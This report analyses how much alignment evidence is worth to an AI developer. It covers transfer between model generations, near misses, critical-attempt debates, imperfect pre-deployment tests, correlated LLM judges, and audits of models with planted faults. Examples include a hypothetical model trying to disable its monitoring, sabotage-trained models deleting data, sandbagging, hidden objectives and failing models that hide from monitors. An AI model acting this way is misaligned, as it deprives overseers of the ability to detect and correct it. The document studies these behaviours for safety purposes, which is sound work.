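Evidence that arrives too late for a developer to correct anything may still inform its decisions about the next model trained by the same methods, though imperfectly, because the next model is different. OpenAI used its 2026 incidents this way when it turned them into tests for later models.

The evidence's value to the next decision depends on how well it transfers to the next model. Let t be the probability that the next model has the same outcome as the present one because the same causes are at work. Otherwise, its alignment is independent of the present model's, with the usual 8 percent chance of failure. The next model therefore fails with probability t + (1 − t) × 0.08 if the present one fails, and (1 − t) × 0.08 if the present one works.

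| Transfer | Next model fails, if this one failed | Next model fails, if this one worked | Value to the next decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 17.2% | 7.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 6% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 4% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 7.2 |

At t = 0.5, for instance, bad news about the present model raises the next one's probability of failure to 54 percent. Deploying the next model would then be worth 10 − 54 = −44, so the developer holds it back. Good news lowers the probability to 4 percent, but this doesn't change the decision, since the developer was already going to deploy at 8 percent. Bad news arrives 8 percent of the time and avoids a loss of 44, so the expected value of the evidence is 0.08 × 44, or about 3.5.

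If transfer is below about 2 percent, the evidence is worth nothing even after a failure, because the next model's probability of failure stays under the 10 percent threshold. Transfer also declines with each generation. If it is one half between a model and its successor, it may be only one quarter two generations later. Evidence worth 3.5 for the first decision would then be worth 1.7 for the second, assuming the developer learned nothing else in between.

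The calculation assumes that the developer learns what happened. The developer may not find out if the model hid its failure, or if the people harmed never traced the harm back to the model. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the developer responds to bad news by changing its training method. Changing the method may reduce the risk, but it also makes the next model less like the last one. The old evidence is then less relevant, so a developer that changes its method after every incident is always releasing a model that is slightly untested.

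### Records that contain only successes

If a failure kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people, the recoverable share is zero and nobody trains a successor, so late evidence has no value for either recovery or later decisions. The record available to any later developer also can't include such a failure, because no developer would be left to consult it afterward.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argue that people underestimate some natural risks because a catastrophe that destroys all observers can't appear in any observer's past. Scientists estimate how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt from how often they have done so, and for catastrophes of this kind the estimate will be too low. On this view, humanity's long survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because anyone able to ask how rare they are must have survived.

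Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes this. He imagines a long series of generations, each preceded by a possible eruption that could end all life. Histories with many eruptions are less likely to leave survivors, so survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce. But a long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and in his model the two effects cancel. Survivors should therefore estimate the rate from the frequency they have seen, much as they would estimate the bias of a coin.

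Thomas gives the example of someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because the sample included only people who had already lived to 100. If ten young people on the diet had been picked at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how the sample was chosen. The argument seems right, and it also counts against judging an alignment method by the models still in service. Developers withdraw the models that fail, so the remaining ones will look good whether or not the method works.

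Suppose a developer avoids this mistake and counts all twenty models it has released, none of which failed seriously. If each had an 8 percent chance of failing, the probability of a clean record would be 0.92 to the power of 20, or about 19 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be about 82 percent. A clean record is therefore a little more than four times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it useful but limited evidence for that rate. Even if each model had a 14 percent chance of failing, well above the break-even probability, a clean record would occur about one time in twenty.

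The larger difficulty is that none of the twenty may have been capable of a terminal failure. If so, their record gives some evidence about ordinary failures but contains no trials for terminal ones, and the developer must again ask how well the evidence transfers.

### Near misses

A record can also mislead when people misclassify the events in it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, although the statistical risk has not fallen.

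An example with made-up numbers shows how much the classification matters. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring software during a task, and the attempt fails only because a server happens to be down. Say such an attempt has a 30 percent chance if alignment failed and a 1 percent chance if it worked. The developer should then raise its estimate of the probability that alignment failed from 8 percent to 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.0092), or about 72 percent.

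Now suppose that the developer's log records only harm, and someone enters "none". If a failing model has a 90 percent chance of getting through the period without causing harm and a sound one always does, the developer will lower its probability that the model is failing from 8 percent to about 7.3 percent. It will have treated a near miss, one of the most alarming things it could have seen, as mild reassurance. Not every near miss has this effect, and Tinsley and colleagues discuss when people respond with action instead of complacency. A developer can partly address the problem by recording what the model attempted and what stopped it, whether or not anyone was hurt.

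Near misses matter most where failure would be irreversible, because they may be the only bad news that a developer can still act on.

### Is there a single decisive attempt?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence is a case of this kind that allows no second attempt. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides time into Before, when no AI could kill everyone if it tried, and After, when one could. Developers can test their alignment methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

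The supplement compares this with making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers might trick an AI into believing it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick differs from one that can recognise real chances. Researchers might also study an AI's internal workings and predict how they would change once the chance was real. That prediction needs a theory of how such minds work, and nobody can fully test the theory before the chance is real.

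Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks they can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in June 2022, he expects AI to improve gradually, so developers will have trained and corrected slightly less capable systems before any system can decisively overpower people. He thinks researchers can study even deception in advance. He is not optimistic about institutions, though, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the early failures may not force them to solve it.

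A similar exchange followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, as writing that if progress is continuous "we’ll have more than one shot at the goal". The rebuttal is that the "It" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. In reply, Collier claimed only that gradual progress might be enough, and identified the crux as whether it gives people more than one shot.

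In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies ever thinking that people could learn nothing beforehand. Before NASA launched Mars Observer, it had learned from earlier probes, tested the craft on the ground and knew the relevant physics, but it still lost the craft. He argues that the step from today's AI to superintelligence is much bigger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that people understand how an AI works internally far less well than NASA understood space. Several commenters concluded that the disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry over.

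The transfer model shows why the quantity matters so much. With the larger loss of 990, the break-even probability is 1 percent. If the previous model worked and t = 0.5, the next model's probability of failure falls from 8 to 4 percent. The developer should still hold the model back, as it would have done without the evidence, so the evidence is worth nothing to the release decision. The probability falls below 1 percent only if t is above 0.875. At t = 0.9, it is 0.8 percent, and deploying is worth 2.0.

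Christiano's gradual path is a reason to expect high transfer, since each model closely resembles the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to part of this argument. Capability may grow smoothly while the situation changes abruptly, because at some point an AI that could not have taken over becomes able to, and it may behave differently when it notices. Their analogies are much weaker evidence of how much transfer drops. The loss of a space probe shows that careful engineers can fail at something new, but it doesn't help us estimate t for language models.

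The incidents at OpenAI support the claim that failures come first in smaller, correctable forms. Developers also fixed problems they found, such as the attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted in tests and GPT-6 Astra did not. But all of those models were operating Before, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, so we can't learn from them whether a fix would hold in a model that knew it could get away with an attack.

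More attempts also bring more risk, not just more learning. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a critic who is evidently the researcher Sam Marks describes a series of critical attempts, one at each level of capability, each with some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe. He expects preparation with weaker systems to lower those probabilities substantially. Without enough preparation, the risks add up, and five attempts at 2 percent each carry a total risk of nearly 10 percent.

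The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a decisive attempt. He points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical attempt, since one can't learn from drinking poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. Being unable to try again is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising where less is at stake. He says that whether such practice is possible with AI is a separate question.

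Carlsmith defines the critical point as the moment when AI could disempower all humans if it tried, and he thinks people should work to prevent any single system from reaching it. They could do so by spreading power widely and strengthening defences as AI improves. In this report's terms, that would keep the recoverable share above zero. He considers such prevention plausible for one AI acting alone, but it is harder against many AIs acting together, because the defences against any one of them would probably depend on the others.

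## Pricing weaker evidence that arrives before the decision

A developer can price an imperfect test that it runs before the release in much the same way as the clairvoyant's call. But the clairvoyant is never wrong, while a real test flags some models whose alignment works and passes some whose alignment fails.

### The value of an imperfect test

Suppose a test flags 60 percent of the models whose alignment fails (its detection rate, s) and 10 percent of the models whose alignment works (its false-alarm rate, f). These rates are illustrative, like the rest of the example. Real rates are hard to obtain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current evaluation methods unreliable.

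Raiffa and Schlaifer's method applies here too. The developer updates on each possible result, averages the value of the best choice after each one, and subtracts the value it could expect without the test.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 80 would have failing alignment, and the test would flag 48 of them and pass 32. Of the 920 sound models, it would flag 92 and pass 828. So 48 of the 140 flagged models, or 34.3 percent, would be failing, compared with 32 of the 860 that pass, or 3.7 percent.

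| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of failure afterward | Value of deploying | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 14% | 34.3% | −24.3 | hold back, worth 0 |
| Pass | 86% | 3.7% | 6.3 | deploy, worth 6.3 |

The average is 0.14 × 0 + 0.86 × 6.28 = 5.40. Without the test the developer could expect 2.0, so the test is worth 3.40, or 47 percent of the 7.2 that perfect information would be worth.

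Nearly two thirds of the flagged models are sound, and the developer should still hold all of them back. Each mistaken hold costs 10 and each release it prevents of a failing model saves 90. A shorter formula uses this directly:

value of the test = p × s × L − (1 − p) × f × G = 4.32 − 0.92 = 3.40

The formula holds only if the developer would deploy without the test and would hold back after a flag. If the developer would hold back without the test, the test's value comes from releasing models that pass, and the formula becomes (1 − p) × (1 − f) × G − p × (1 − s) × L. When the relevant formula gives a negative number, the test is worth 0, because the developer can ignore the result.

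Medical researchers use a version of the same formula to compare diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines a test's net benefit as the share of true positives minus the share of false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold for acting. Here the net benefit is 0.048 − 0.092 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.038, which is 3.40 divided by the loss of 90. This version has the advantage that people need to agree only on the threshold, because it implies how bad one error is relative to the other. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20 percent is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

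In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville suggests rejecting any test that costs more than half the value of perfect information as a quicker check. His reason is that real tests are far from perfect, though he says he can't document the rule. It works for the test above, which is worth slightly less than half of 7.2. But a test with a 90 percent detection rate and the same false-alarm rate would be worth 5.56, and following the rule would mean wrongly rejecting it at a price of 4.

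All of this assumes that a flag stops the release. A developer that overrides half of its flags at random gets half the value, 1.70. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which follows one firm's AI agent in use, similarly argues that evaluation has value only when repairs depend on its results. The evaluators had new findings every fortnight, but the firm changed the production system only three times in five months. After the April change, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. The firm seems to have lacked repairs more than information, although the record would look the same if it had bundled many changes into a few releases.

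### When an informative test is worth nothing

A flag changes the decision only if it takes the probability of failure above the break-even point of 10 percent. That requires p × s × L to be larger than (1 − p) × f × G, which means:

s / f > (1 − p) × G / (p × L) = 9.2 / 7.2 = 1.28

The test above easily meets this condition, since it is six times as likely to flag a failing model as a sound one. Now suppose another test flags 60 percent of failing models and 50 percent of sound ones. A flag from it raises the probability of failure from 8 to 9.4 percent, and a pass lowers it to 6.5 percent. The developer still deploys after either result, so the test has no value for this decision.

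Doctors face the same problem. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter for physicians, describes men whose chest pain is so typical of heart disease that 90 percent of them have it. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98 percent, and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would still start treatment at 76 percent, so the test doesn't help them decide whether to treat.

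The value of a test therefore depends on the prior as well as on the error rates. For the test with 60 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms:

| Prior probability of failure | Choice without the test | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | deploy | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4% | deploy | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 8% | deploy | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| 10% | either | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 15% | hold back | 2.25 | 8.5 |
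| 20% | hold back | 0 | 8.0 |

At a prior of 1 percent, the probability of failure stays below 10 percent even if the test flags the model. At a prior of 20 percent, a pass lowers it to exactly 10 percent, where deploying is worth no more than holding back. A developer that starts at 20 percent therefore gains nothing from this test, although it would gain a great deal from knowing for certain whether the model would fail. It needs a better test or other evidence.

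Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the two ends of this range for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. In the example, the thresholds are 1.8 and 20 percent. The test's costs and risks narrow the range, so if running the test costs 1, it is worthwhile only for priors between 3.6 and 17.8 percent.

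These limits are partly an artefact of treating the test as a simple pass or fail. Many tests give a score, and the developer chooses how bad a score has to be to count as a flag. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that doctors who treat such a test as having fixed error rates will test too little, because the best cut-off changes with the prior. Suppose the example's test allows three cut-offs:

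| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value at a 1% prior | Value at 8% | Value at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only very bad scores count as flags | 30% | 1% | 0.17 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Moderately bad scores count | 60% | 10% | 0 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Slightly bad scores count | 80% | 30% | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A developer that starts out worried should make the test harder to pass. At a prior of 20 percent, this raises the test's value from zero to 2.0, even though the test itself is no better. A developer that reports only "pass" or "fail" loses this option, so keeping the scores is better.

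### How much accuracy is earliness worth?

With the 8 percent prior, perfect evidence that arrives after release is worth 7.2 times the recoverable share, and the early test is worth 3.40. This mediocre test, run before release, is therefore worth as much as perfect evidence that arrives when the developer can still avert 47 percent of the loss (3.40 / 7.2).

How many days that allows depends on how fast the loss becomes irreversible. Suppose the recoverable share after t days is exp(−t / 30), which falls by about 3 percent a day and is down to 37 percent after a month. The share reaches 47 percent after 30 × ln(7.2 / 3.40), or about 22.5 days. A call from the clairvoyant two weeks after the release would be worth 4.5, so the developer should prefer it to the test. After a month, the call would be worth 2.6, and the developer should prefer the test.

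| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value of the early test | Equivalent to learning the truth this long after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 5.56 | 8 days |
| 60% | 5% | 3.86 | 19 days |
| 60% | 10% | 3.40 | 22.5 days |
| 60% | 30% | 1.56 | 46 days |
| 30% | 10% | 1.24 | 53 days |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | never |

A weaker test is worth choosing only if the alternative is evidence that arrives even later. Among tests that can change the decision, each percentage point off the false-alarm rate is worth 0.092, and each point added to the detection rate is worth 0.072. A point on the false-alarm rate is worth more because it affects sound models, which are more than eleven times as common as failing ones, while a missed failure is only nine times as bad as a false alarm.

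The delay at which learning the truth is worth only as much as the test depends heavily on how fast the harm becomes irreversible. If half of the remaining loss becomes irreversible every week, that delay is about 7.6 days after release. If the loss builds up evenly over ten weeks, it is a little over five weeks. The delay also depends on the prior. A developer with a 4 percent prior, facing the 30-day decay, should prefer the truth to the test if the truth arrives within 33 days of release, because false alarms reduce the test's value more when failures are rarer.

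Late evidence is also imperfect, which favours the test. The monitoring in the earlier example catches 80 percent of failing models. To be worth 3.40, it has to catch them while at least 63 percent of the loss is still recoverable, which means within 14 days under the 30-day decay.

### Testing a model you can withdraw

A developer can usually both test a model before release and withdraw it afterward if it turns out to be bad, but the benefits partly overlap. If perfect late evidence lets the developer recover half the loss, a failing model that gets released causes a loss of 45 instead of 90. The test's value then falls to 0.08 × 0.6 × 45 − 0.92 = 1.24.

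| | No late evidence | Perfect late evidence, half the loss recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 2.00 | 5.60 |
| Test before release | 5.40 | 6.84 |

The test alone adds 3.40, and the late evidence alone adds 3.60. Together they add 4.84 rather than 7.00, because each prevents some of the harm that the other would have prevented. If the developer could recover more than about 79 percent of the loss, the test would add nothing, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

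A test before deployment can also save the developer the cost of monitoring. Suppose monitoring costs 2. Without the test, monitoring is worth 3.60, so the developer pays for it. After the test, monitoring would add only 1.44, so the developer drops it. The developer then expects 5.40 with the test alone, which is less than the 5.60 it could expect with monitoring alone, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If the test is free, the developer still comes out ahead because it saves the 2.

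*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of people who receive advice from an AI and then decide how much more to check. More informative advice can discourage valuable checks before the advice is accurate enough to replace them, though the paper proves that this can't happen in some simple classification problems. A developer can check for this effect by recording how much monitoring each AI model gets after passing its tests.

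The table also assumes that withdrawal works equally well on every failing model. But the failing models that pass the test may be the ones that are good at hiding, and they may hide from the monitoring too. Suppose the developer can recover five sixths of the loss from the failing models that the test would flag, and nothing from the others. The average recoverable share is still one half, but deploying a failing model that the test would flag now loses only 15, so the test prevents less loss than its false alarms cause. With both safeguards, the developer's expected payoff falls from 6.84 to 5.60, because the 40 percent of failing models that pass the test now cause their full loss.

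### Adding a second test

Suppose the developer can run a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests make their errors independently. The developer should then hold the model back if either test flags it, because one flag and one pass still leave an 18.8 percent probability of failure. Together the tests catch 84 percent of failing models and flag 19 percent of sound ones. The pair is worth 4.30, and the first test alone is worth 3.40, so the second test adds 0.90.

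If both tests flag exactly the same models, the second test adds nothing, however accurate each is on its own. If both tests miss the same failing models but their false alarms are independent, a model with only one flag must be sound, so the developer should hold back only after two flags. It still catches 60 percent of failing models, but the false alarm rate falls to 1 percent, so the second test adds 0.83. A developer that still held back after any flag would do 0.83 worse than with a single test.

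Most pairs of tests will lie in between. If the correlation between the two tests' results is c, both among failing models and among sound ones, the additional test is worth 0.90 × (1 − c). At a correlation of 0.56, it is worth 0.40. An independent test with the same false-alarm rate that caught only half of the failing models would be worth 0.61, so the developer should prefer it to the more accurate but correlated test.

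The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested language models as judges. The models chose the better of two responses, and the study compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

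Hossain and colleagues express this overlap as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × c), where n is the number of judges and c is their average correlation. Their main panel had ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models were equivalent to 1.4. These figures summarise how much independent information a panel has, but they don't predict how accurate its majority vote will be. The study also didn't measure alignment tests. But developers increasingly use models to supervise other models, and if several tests rely on similar judges, their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

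Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models. Among the frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation across companies as within one. Combining frontier models with weaker open ones gave much more independent evidence. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models tended to go wrong in the same places.

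In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much can depend on whether stacked safeguards fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the three alignment methods easiest to use today share almost all of their general weaknesses. They reviewed methods of training and changing models, not tests, but a test could easily share a training method's weakness if it looks for a failure in the same way the training tried to prevent it.

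Measuring the overlap is possible in principle. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends working out a follow-up test's error rates separately for patients who were positive on the original test and patients who were negative, though the chapter adds that people seldom do this. To do this, an AI developer would need a collection of models whose alignment it already knew, and would have to run both tests on all of them.

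Even when tests are independent, the value of each additional one doesn't decline smoothly. In the example, a third test adds only 0.11, because the developer deploys after one flag out of three and the extra result rarely changes the decision. A fourth adds 1.02, so a developer that stopped because the third added so little would have stopped too early.

At a prior of 20 percent, one test is worth nothing, but two independent tests are worth 3.60 because passing both lowers the probability of failure to 4.7 percent. One test combined with perfect late evidence that saves half the loss is also worth 3.60, although neither is worth anything alone. Testing and withdrawal reduce each other's value when either alone would be enough to change what the developer does, which is not the case here.

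Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove a general version of this. If no result from one source would change the decision by itself, that source can't reduce the value of another and may increase it. In their example, a source that is worthless alone makes another 25 percent more valuable by ruling out a possibility that had limited the other's value. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, point out that the same two weather observations can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. A developer should therefore hesitate to discard a test just because it wouldn't change the decision by itself, and should estimate the combined value of all the tests it might run.

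### When one test is better for everyone

So far, the value of a test has depended on the developer's prior, gain and loss. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one test is better than another whatever those numbers are.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which test A is more informative than test B if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with A anything they could achieve with B. Blackwell connected this definition to a condition that doesn't mention decisions. A is at least as informative as B if someone who sees only A's results, and doesn't know the truth, can imitate B by adding random noise to them. Economists call B a garbling of A.

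If B is a garbled version of A, anyone who has A can produce B from it, so A can't be worse for them. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so if A is at least as good for everyone, B must be a garbled version of A. Blackwell proved this for problems with two states, such as alignment working or failing. Other statisticians extended the result to more states for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the finite-outcome restriction.

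If a coin toss after each flag decides whether to ignore it, the test with 60 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms becomes a test with 30 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. The second test has fewer false alarms, but nobody should prefer it, because a developer that has the first test and wants fewer false alarms can toss the coin itself.

With two states and two results, the error rates are enough to check the ordering. A is at least as good as B for everyone if a flag from A is at least as alarming as a flag from B, and a pass from A is at least as reassuring as a pass from B. This means that s / f must be at least as high for A as for B, and (1 − s) / (1 − f) must be at least as low.

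The original test detects 60 percent of misaligned models and falsely flags 10 percent of aligned ones. The harder version detects 80 percent and falsely flags 30 percent. A flag from the original is stronger evidence of misalignment, with a likelihood ratio of 6 against 2.7, but a pass from the harder version is stronger evidence of alignment, with a ratio of 0.29 against 0.44. The original is worth more at a prior of 8 percent, and the harder version is worth more at 20 percent. People with the same prior can also disagree about which test is better if they assign different losses to deploying a misaligned model. At 8 percent, someone who puts that loss at 200 instead of 90 would value the harder version at 3.24 and the original at 1.88.

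If one picks two informative tests at random, with every combination of error rates equally likely, one of them is better for everyone in two cases out of three. But developers rarely choose between random tests, because they will already have dropped those that are worse in every way. Among the remaining tests, those that detect more misalignment also tend to raise more false alarms.

The ordering also becomes much harder to satisfy once alignment can fail in more than one way. Suppose one test is better at detecting models that deceive their users and another is better at detecting models that tamper with their monitoring. A developer worried mainly about deception should choose differently from one worried mainly about tampering, so neither test can be better for both. To be better for everyone, a test has to be at least as good at telling apart every pair of states. Each new kind of failure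 adds pairs on which it could fall short, so most pairs of realistic tests have no ranking that everyone could accept.

*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an ordering by Erich Lehmann that can rank more tests because it considers only problems in which states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions suit higher states. Choosing how widely to release a model based on how well aligned it is might be such a problem. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) also explains that two tests that can't be ranked on their own can become rankable when the developer adds the same independent evidence to both.

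Blackwell's comparison assumes that both results arrive before the choice. If they did, the clairvoyant's message would be at least as good as any test for every developer, since a developer could imitate the test by adding noise to the truth. But a developer can't use a message that arrives 25 days after release to imitate a test result needed on release day. With the 30-day decay, that message is worth 3.1 to the developer in the example, while the test that misses four in ten failing models is worth 3.4.

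## Estimating how often pre-deployment alignment tests are wrong

The detection and false-alarm rates in the example are illustrative. To measure real ones, a developer would have to run its test on many models whose alignment it already knew. An error of twenty or thirty percentage points in either rate can change whether the test seems worth running.

Few models have known alignment. Developers have confirmed few serious alignment failures, and a test that does well on those may do much worse on failures that nobody has noticed. Aligned models are also hard to confirm, because a model with a clean record may not have failed yet. Researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into an ordinary model, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it.

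### Audits of models with planted faults

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an audit of a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors identified the hidden objective. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is more informative about auditors than about the range of possible failures. It also cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because no team examined a model without a hidden objective.

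Anthropic later tested the audit it runs on its models before release (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and classified all five correctly.

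The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had marked incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder oddities. The researcher found them by carefully reading the conversations with the worst scores, which raised the number of saboteurs the audit caught from one to all three.

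Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide or to recognise tests, which made them easier to catch. The audit also covered only three saboteurs and two benign models. An audit with a true detection rate of only 37 percent would still catch all three saboteurs about 5 percent of the time, and one with a true false-alarm rate of 78 percent would still clear both benign models about 5 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10 percent, a developer would have to test 29 benign models without flagging any.

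*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task that the UK's AI Security Institute set its auditors, which was to detect models that hide their abilities during tests, known as sandbagging. One team trained two models to sandbag and three harmless ones with distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

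Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate, and hiding an ability is a different failure from sabotage. But few audits count false alarms at all, and this one shows how much the count depends on which harmless models the auditors see. Here, the people who supplied the harmless models were trying to make them look as if they were hiding an ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues report much larger numbers. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent using the best tool, which had another model write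 many varied texts for the target to continue.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and were then trained with a penalty for confessing. Some tools that helped on the easiest group made the agent worse on the hardest.

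With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a detection rate of 22.2 percent would make the example's test worth 0.68, and one of 58.0 percent would make it worth 3.26. But we can't estimate the false-alarm rate from the study, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. The scoring is too lenient in that the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, and it would have made ten guesses about a sound model too. It is also too strict, because a developer can hold a model back without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

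| Audit | Failing models found | Sound models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden objective, March 2025 | One model, by 3 of 4 teams | None in the audit |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary conversation | 35.5% of runs | None in the audit |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | None in the audit |

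It isn't clear whether planted faults make detection look better or worse than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make a planted fault easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about it, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that developed the same behaviour on its own might reveal it in its reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the auditors.

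### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a model and sees no failure. If the true failure rate per trial is q, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For a model that has ten million conversations a day, the bound leaves room for a lot of failures:

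| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The table shows only the rates that a clean test can rule out by itself, and only if the trials resemble real use and the graders recognise every failure. If the graders miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

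If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of conversations, a test of n conversations catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A test of 10,000 conversations therefore has a 60 percent chance of catching a model that misbehaves in about one conversation in 11,000. The failure rate q is different from the probability that alignment fails.

Suppose half of all failing models misbehave once in a thousand conversations and the other half once in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations then catches almost all of the first half and 1 percent of the second, so its detection rate is 50.5 percent. A test of 100,000 conversations has a detection rate of 54.8 percent. If the larger test raises no more false alarms than the smaller one, the extra 90,000 conversations are worth only 0.31.

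Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more from each prompt. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer one time in 200 will usually look safe if the tester sends it once. They therefore estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the behaviour, either by sending it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly. Then they look at how p grows among the worst prompts. If only one prompt in n has a probability of at least p, they expect roughly

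ln(1 / n) = a × score + b, where score = −ln(−ln p)

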